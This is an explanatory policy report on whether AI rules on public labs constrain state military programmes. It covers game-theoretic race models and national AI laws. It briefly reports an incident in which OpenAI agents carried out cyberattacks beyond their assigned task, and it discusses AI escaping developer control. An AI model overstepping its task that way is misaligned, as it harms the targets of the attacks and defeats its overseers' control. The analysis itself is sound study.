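# Competition between states over AI, and why rules on public labs may not bind governments

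## What does it mean that rules on public labs do not bind states?

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on the companies that train and sell it. Governments write those rules, but they also buy AI, sometimes build it, and compete with one another to have the most capable systems. Their armed forces and intelligence services are often not bound by the laws that companies must follow. It is therefore unclear how much rules on companies can achieve if development can continue in a part of the state that the rules do not cover.

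In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 13 November, however, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, though the programmes stayed the same. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as “decisive military superiority across every domain”, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

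Half of the problem is that several governments compete and no authority stands above them. A company that ignores a statute faces a court and eventually the police, but no comparable authority can enforce rules on the United States or China. Political scientists call such a world multipolar when it has several independent centres of power, none of which can impose rules on the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states in this position build up their own strength because they cannot count on anyone's help, and that they seek safety more than dominance. The US government does not want this to change much. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *Executive Order Rebrands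 AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

The rules in force and under discussion are also written for companies. In the US Congress, members of both parties support bills that would require frontier AI developers to adopt a framework for managing risk, according to the law firm survey Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under the outline for a law that Amodei published on 30 November, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and a government authority could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' summary in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. An army that trained its own model would take the same steps and run the same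 risks, but the summary includes no such duties for armies.

A public lab is an AI developer that works openly under civil law, such as OpenAI in the United States or DeepSeek in China. "Public" here means publicly known and does not refer to ownership. A state programme is AI development or adaptation run by or for a government's armed forces or intelligence services, often in secret. A model that a public lab trains under civil law can later become part of a state programme, for example through a government contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as reported in Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'*.

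### Two meanings of “super intelligence”

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". This is the term's older meaning, and the one researchers usually intend. No such system currently exists (UA.News, *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*).

The US government now uses almost the same words for something far more ordinary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing the term “artificial intelligence” with “Super Intelligence”, or SI, in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order the same day. Existing laws and contracts keep the old wording. SI covers the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.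 That law describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, which includes software that predicts when a ship's engine will need repair.

The armed forces adopted the term quickly. *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that a Navy memo in October extended it to operation orders, wargame documentation and much else. Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Its scope may change again. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* (IBTimes UK) reports that in late November Trump claimed the head of the US securities regulator would soon make the term mandatory, without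 specifying for whom.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. The government's policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says “America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it.” Under the order's definition, this is a race for AI in general, and the site's initiatives include school lessons and building permits for data centres. An official in Beijing who knows only the older meaning could think Washington is announcing an attempt to build a machine that outthinks everyone. Here, “superintelligence” as one word has the older meaning, and “SI” is always the government's term.

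### What it takes to build a frontier model, and to use one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. To make one, engineers collect an enormous amount of text, computer code and other data and split it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that later predictions are slightly better. These numbers, called the model weights, contain everything the model has learned.

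The computing power that this takes, known as compute, is measurable. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A specialised chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips working together would need two and a half weeks.

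A developer therefore needs thousands of chips, a data centre with the electricity to run them, data, staff who know how to keep a training run from failing, and money for all of it. Of these, chips are the easiest for outsiders to control. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare them to uranium in the nuclear age, and note that production depends heavily on Taiwan. Money is less of an obstacle for a large state. The same authors put the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, at 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $120 billion in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. They also observe that today's nearest equivalents are corporate projects, so private companies now have most of the chips and experienced staff.

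Using a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so the training run in the example used as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight, the model is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight data-centre chips. Whoever has that file can run the model and can also train it further on their own data, for instance to stop it refusing certain requests. Serving a whole army would take many more servers but would not require repeating the training.

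A state can obtain a powerful model without building one, by signing a contract, downloading published weights, or stealing a copy. But having the model does not give it the ability to build the next one, and rivals will soon have something better.

AI is also dual use, meaning the same system serves civil and military purposes. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find them for an attacker too. A law that covers only civil AI can therefore apply to one copy of a model but not to an identical copy used by the military.

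### Four premises

Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They state the claim about rules and states more directly than most. Governments see in AI a means to military dominance, they argue, and “voluntary industry pauses or attempts to exclude government involvement cannot change this reality”. The sentence concerns voluntary pauses. It does not settle what a binding law could do, least of all a law that also controlled what companies may supply to armies. The wider claim, that rules on public labs leave state programmes free to carry on, rests on four premises:

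1. Governments have reason to race one another for powerful AI.
2. The rules exempt them.
3. They could build powerful systems without the public labs.
4. Other states could neither see such a programme nor stop it.

It helps to take them separately, because different evidence bears on each and the claim changes shape depending on which one fails.

Governments plausibly have reason to race to develop AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to automate labour and speed up the invention of weapons, so a state that fell behind might lose both wealth and security. But they also hold that a race endangers every participant, because a state that lost control of its AI while rushing would put all the others at risk. Governments therefore have reasons both to race and to hold back. The main question is whether each would still race if it could trust the others to hold back.

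Lawyers have to determine law by law whether the rules exempt states. Some statutes contain a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity. Others may exclude states implicitly, by placing duties only on businesses that offer a product. Even if a law did cover an army's own models, it would still be unclear who could enforce it against a secret programme.

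The evidence on whether states can do without the labs is mixed. A government can pay for chips, but the Pentagon explained its 2025 contracts as a way to draw on the "technology and talent" of the leading companies, which suggests that it preferred buying to building that year. If states get their best models from public labs, rules that slow the labs also slow the states, even when governments are exempt.

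*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the premise that a state could keep a dangerous AI project secret. Its deterrence proposal assumes that rival states can detect such a project and sabotage it with relative ease. Anyone who disagrees needs to show that a state could hide a programme from other states while using thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Whether programmes can be hidden also determines whether an agreement between states is worth signing, because each party must be able to verify that the others are keeping it.

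The strongest version of the claim requires all four premises to be true, so a person can find each one likely and still doubt the claim. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent should give the whole claim only about 41%. The premises are probably not independent, since a government that feels it must race will also tend to write exemptions for itself and hide its work, so the joint probability could be higher.

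### Three conclusions that people draw

Some people conclude that rules on labs are futile or even harmful, because a country that restrains its own companies only gives a rival the lead. Trump comes closest to this view among those in power. Alberto reports that he refused the slowdown that the companies proposed, on the grounds that “whoever wins AI wins”. He objects to slowing down but accepts some commitments by companies. On the day he renamed AI, he also signed an accord on internal controls with six company leaders and called it morally binding, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành “siêu trí tuệ”*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Reuters and CNBC.

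Even if all four premises hold, rules on labs would not necessarily be futile, because they have purposes other than keeping powerful AI away from states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* recounts that Amodei wrote partly in response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. A rule that made such accidents rarer would be worth having whatever armies did. Amodei shares the fear of rivals, writing that “We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first,” but he uses it only to argue against stopping altogether, and he still asks for binding rules on companies. The last of his three proposed steps is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

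Others conclude that the rules must bind states as well. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest. Their bill, outlined in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would bar any “person or entity” from developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who tried. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

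Two details limit how far the bill would solve the problem. Sanders and Casar do not specify in their outline whether a federal agency, such as the Pentagon, counts as an entity. Their threshold is also lower than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, since it covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Regulators would have to decide when a model had met that threshold, and foreign governments would have to accept their judgment.

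The remaining conclusion is that the state should take charge of AI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a start-up is not fit to control superintelligence, and that the US government would and should end up leading its development. The case for state control is that fewer independent projects mean fewer chances for a reckless one, and that a government may be more patient than a company under commercial pressure. But government control would concentrate a great deal of power in a few people, and it would replace competition between companies with competition between states that have a history of mistrust. It would also move the most capable models from public labs into state programmes, where the existing rules apply least.

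## Why do governments race when all might prefer to slow down?

A government can believe that a race for powerful AI is dangerous and still join it. Whether joining is a mistake depends on what the government stands to gain, what it risks, and what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this decision. Its models leave out nearly everything about real governments, so their numbers are not forecasts, but they show which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

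### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Suppose two states each choose either to race or to hold back, and their gains in wealth and security are measured in arbitrary units. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 5. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, in which case each state loses 20 instead of receiving these gains. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do.

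Let p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. A state that races alone expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and its rival expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. Racing therefore yields 7 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 0 rather than −1.1 if the rival races. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end at 0, although both could have had 6 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do not help, because each state does better by breaking its promise even if it is sure that the other will keep theirs.

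Now let p = 0.3 and q = 0.4. Racing alone brings 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is worse than the 6 from holding back together. But a state that holds back while its rival races expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3, slightly worse than the 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 it would get by racing too. Each state does best by doing what the other does. This is the stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one results depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back.

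| Probability of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | 6 | 7 | −1.1 | 0 |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.4 | 6 | 1 | −5.3 | −5 |
| p = 0.4, q = 0.5 | 6 | −2 | −7.4 | −7.5 |

In the last row, the risk is high enough that holding back is slightly better even against a rival that races. With these payoffs, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once p exceeds about 0.13.

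How much a state must trust its rival in a stag hunt also varies. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 6% chance that its rival will do the same, since it gains 5 if the rival holds back and loses only 0.3 if the rival races. At p = 0.15 and q = 0.25, that chance must be at least 64%.

Both governments have to believe in the danger, however. If one of them thinks p is 0.1, it will race regardless. If its rival knows this, it will race as well, even if it thinks p is 0.3 and q is 0.4.

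### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams choose to be while they race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

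A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

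s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes out above 1. More enmity and more teams both lead to less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
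|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because teams can work out when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, while a team that knows it is strong can be careful and still have a good chance. When all capabilities are public, even the leader cuts safety if it sees a rival close behind.

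Both results have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when risk-taking matters a lot and enmity is low. Adding teams increases the risk unless each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

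### Can a shared catastrophe deter a race?

It seems natural that a bad enough disaster would stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In his model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

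leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state prefers to lead if leading has a higher payoff than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes V > I / ((1 − 2S)π). If the winner takes everything (S = 0), with I = 1 and π = 0.8, each state prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds 1.25, whether it would lose 20 or 2,000 in a catastrophe.

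The leader expects an overall gain only if V exceeds 6.25 when D is 20, or 26.25 when D is 100. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of V at which states deploy even though they expect a net loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region. It can even speed up the race when each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, because each then believes that winning reduces the danger.

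The cancellation depends on comparing leading with following. The model describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes that its rival will deploy, so it has no outcome in which both states wait. In the worked example, this matches the choice a state faces when its rival races, −5 against −5.3 at the higher risk. Catastrophe makes up most of both numbers, so it hardly affects the choice. If the rival holds back, however, a state can avoid the catastrophe altogether by holding back too.

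According to Tan, RAND Corporation researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached the opposite conclusion by modelling states that have not yet begun to race. They found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work safe. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing without a catastrophe is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

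When two equally capable states can predict the winner fairly well from their capabilities and W = 1, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. If W stays at 1 but the outcome is less predictable, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up then does less to secure victory.

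Even when both states pause in this model, one of them eventually wins safely, so the model supports delaying superintelligence to make it safe more than never building it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. This is better evidence of public concern than of what a head of government would give up, and Trump's refusal of a slowdown in 2026 counts against their claim.

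Unlike these models, two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let each player watch its rival and respond. The players are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh say the results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, so the lead is only temporary.

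When risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, either racing or keeping pace with safety can be stable, and at high risk, only keeping pace with safety is stable. This matches the worked example. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This problem is presumably worse with a classified programme than with a company that sells its models.

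*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they stop at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If the news travels slowly enough, or if each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

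This is compatible with the finding that information raises risk, because the two results concern different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they cannot respond to what their rivals do. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to restraint with restraint of their own. Knowing that a rival is close behind may therefore be dangerous, even where knowing that it has stopped is reassuring. Governments would need verification to know that a rival has stopped, and the inspectors may also learn how advanced its programme is.

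In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how states invest in safety when they have incomplete information about each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite the paper to support the claims that the pressure to cut corners is greatest between nearly equal rivals and that a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for restraint.

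The models disagree mainly because they assume different things about the rival and the prize. If the rival will deploy regardless and the winner takes everything, the size of the catastrophe does not affect a state's decision. A larger catastrophe makes restraint more attractive if one state's restraint can bring about the other's. Even in Tan's model, a state that could reliably confirm its rival was years from deployment would have no reason to rush, and could go back to asking whether deployment was worth the risk.

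### Is the race worth winning?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Proponents hold that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. On this view, a country's security depends on who gets there first, and since others are racing or soon will be, it has to race too.

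Proponents add that AGI could cure diseases and speed up growth, so delay would postpone these benefits, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Aschenbrenner takes this view in *Situational Awareness*. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

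Much of the reply is about the dangers of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several ways in which a race could end in catastrophe, and making AI obey its developers would prevent only one of them. A government could misuse an obedient AGI to dominate others, and a rival that saw this coming might start a war to prevent it. AI could also help one side find the other's nuclear submarines and missiles. Each side would then have less confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike, and more reason to fire early in a crisis.

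Critics of racing also doubt that it helps safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use unless someone can stop the model's release. Proponents can answer that researchers will work faster with better models. This may be true of technical work, but much less so of laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate however good the models are.

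Winning the race may bring less advantage than supporters of racing think. If capability grows gradually, a country slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, and only a very large lead would be decisive. Such a lead is hard to keep, because spies can steal model weights, competitors can train their models on the leader's outputs, and a desperate rival can sabotage data centres. Turning better software into military power also takes factories and weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive, since companies could improve their security and AI might accelerate its own development. But they argue that very fast development would make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control has little reason to accept this last argument.

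They express this in a payoff table that starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 to reflect the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about the prize. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is strictly right, but racing still does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back (both score 3) and better against one that races (1 rather than 0). On these numbers, a cautious government might still race. The case for restraint therefore also needs either the claim that a state can influence its rival, through agreements, deterrence or its own example, or the claim that the catastrophes could be much worse than coming second. The authors mention the second possibility but leave it out of the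 table. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, and argue that such certainty is unrealistic.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, similarly argues, in Roussel and colleagues' summary, that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. If so, a state that expects AGI to be decisive should be more afraid of racing, since rivals who share that expectation have the strongest reason to attack.

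### How fear creates the race

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind, even if no state wants to dominate. If Washington builds data centres because it fears falling behind, Beijing can see the data centres but not whether they are meant for defence, attack or selling software. The dual use of AI makes this problem worse than it is with coastal fortifications, for example, which pose little threat to anyone far from the coast.

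In the stag hunt, such steps lower each side's confidence that the other will hold back. At p = 0.15, where a state needs 64% confidence, a few alarming speeches could be enough to start a race that neither side wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same mechanism, in which a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary and mutual restraint impossible, even if neither was true before.

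Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers moved between countries, and many developers published their model weights. The US government has since declared that it is in a race for superintelligence. This does not prove that it has put speed above everything else, which is how they define racing. But foreign governments may believe it has, and in a security dilemma that belief matters as much as whether it is true.

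Public argument can have a similar effect inside a country. Hendrycks and his co-authors assumed that security agencies would soon take a leading role in AI. In early 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht objected in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that this was a choice and not a certainty. He uses "securitisation" to mean the shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security agencies. He argues that when influential people call this shift inevitable, others adapt their proposals to it, money and attention follow, and eventually it happens without any debate about whether it should.

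Many of those who make the prediction stand to gain if it comes true. Established labs could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors. Defence contractors would get contracts, and safety advocates may win support from Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product but would accept controls on a strategic weapon. Leicht thinks this outcome would make racing worse, because the competition would become military instead of commercial. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside experts and voters to object, and the change would be difficult to reverse once agencies had budgets and companies had contracts to protect.

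Leicht's description of US policy is out of date. A few months before the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, he saw little military involvement and thought general-purpose models had limited military value at the time. The contracts fit his prediction, but they would also have followed if AI had simply become more useful to armies. He allowed that AI's security value might be greater than he thought. He is more convincing when he argues that talk of an inevitable military race can bring security agencies in earlier than the technology requires.

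### More than two states

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this on the grounds that computing power and talent are heavily concentrated, and Tan argues that the catastrophe term cancels between any pair of states, however many there are. But having more than two states creates problems that a two-player model cannot represent.

One reason governments race is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. Suppose five states are racing, and each adds 10 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that would do 20 units of harm to every state. A state that withdraws reduces each state's expected loss by 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, or 10 across all five. If withdrawing means giving up technology worth 5 units to that state, it would gain 2 and lose 5, so it stays in the race.

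A coalition can do better. If three of the five withdraw together, each gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, while the other two keep racing and gain 6 without giving anything up. If one member resumed racing, the remaining two would each get 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, so they would resume too, and all three would lose their gains. Each member therefore has a reason to stay, as long as the others would notice if it left.

An agreement among all five gives each state more, 5 × 2 − 5 = 5, but is harder to keep. A state that leaves gets 8 instead of 5 if the other four stay, and those four would still do better by staying than by returning to the race. To keep everyone in, the members would have to punish those who leave or reward those who stay. The problem is also worse than this example shows, because a state that keeps racing gains from having fewer competitors.

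Restraint can spread through a larger group if everyone can see it. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about stopping extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it stop, and that each of them can expect the others to follow in turn, until the last firm prefers to stop too. This only works if all of them are rational and know that the others are, which is a lot to assume of two governments and even more of ten.

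A follower may also gain by racing while the leader pauses, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In one case their formulas cover, the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If it pauses while the follower races, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. With W = 1 and a catastrophe whose harm is roughly 1.4 to 3.6 times the value of a safe win, the leader still does best by pausing and the follower by racing. An agreement between the United States and China could put a third country in the follower's position if that country were close enough to catch up. A country without the chips or expertise to build frontier models would gain little from the pause unless it could obtain the leaders' model weights.

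The leaders could offer such a country something in return. In a model by Stafford and Trager (2022), a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Sharing can work where a promise of payment would not, because the laggard can still resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Presumably, a laggard far behind cannot credibly threaten to resume the race, while one that is almost level has too much to gain from continuing.

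## Do AI laws apply to armed forces and intelligence services?

Almost no civil AI law places duties on armies or intelligence services. Some laws explicitly exempt them, and others cover only things they rarely do, such as offering a chatbot to the public. Companies that supply armies keep some duties, but how many varies widely from one law to the next.

### Exclusions in Europe and Asia

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two exclusions, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025). The first says that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The second exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national ...". It applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a contractor working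 for an army as well as the army itself.

What counts is therefore the purpose of the system and not who owns it. Recital 24, a paragraph in the Act's preamble that guides courts without creating duties of its own, explains what follows when purposes mix. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces it in full:

- If police or aid workers borrow a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies, and whoever uses the system for the new purpose must make sure that it complies.
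- If a company sells one system for both military and civil purposes, the Act applies and the company must comply. The army can still use the system for military purposes, and the Act does not cover that use.
- If an army adopts a system that a company sold for civil purposes, the army's use is outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the system.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty places its obligations on governments, which must apply it to their own public authorities and to private actors working for them under Article 3. This would include armies, but Article 3(4) excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), governments may choose whether to apply the treaty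 to activities that protect their national security interests, such as the work of an intelligence service, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. A draft of December 2023 exempted only "essential" national security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note, but the final text omits that word.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU Act on this point. Article 4 excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, and lets a presidential decree specify which systems qualify. The executive branch, which runs the army and the intelligence service, therefore also decides how far their exemption extends.

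China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, contain no military exemption. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public, so an army laboratory that builds a model for its own staff would fall outside the Measures. The civilian ministries that issued the Measures also have no authority over the Chinese armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission and are subject to the rules it makes.

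### American states and the federal government

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The binding rules on frontier models come from California, New York and Illinois, which have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

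California's law, known as SB 53, applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. Ten thousand of the chips in the earlier training example would need about nine and a half months to do that much work. Most of the heavier duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million a year. The archive of AI laws AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the duties in detail. A large developer must

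- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of risks from using its models internally.

Under California's SB 53, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

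New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, New York sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and, like California, places duties only on developers. Illinois makes outside evaluation compulsory, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

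SB 53 has no general exemption for companies' military work. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so supplying a new model to the Pentagon counts. The company can redact its report to protect national security, but must describe what kind of information it left out and why. Federal secrecy law would also take priority over any duty to publish. But SB 53 does exclude the government's own conduct, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government". A company therefore has to consider whether its model might escape control, but not whether the Pentagon might lawfully do great harm with it. If a model escaped during lawful work for the Pentagon, lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applied.

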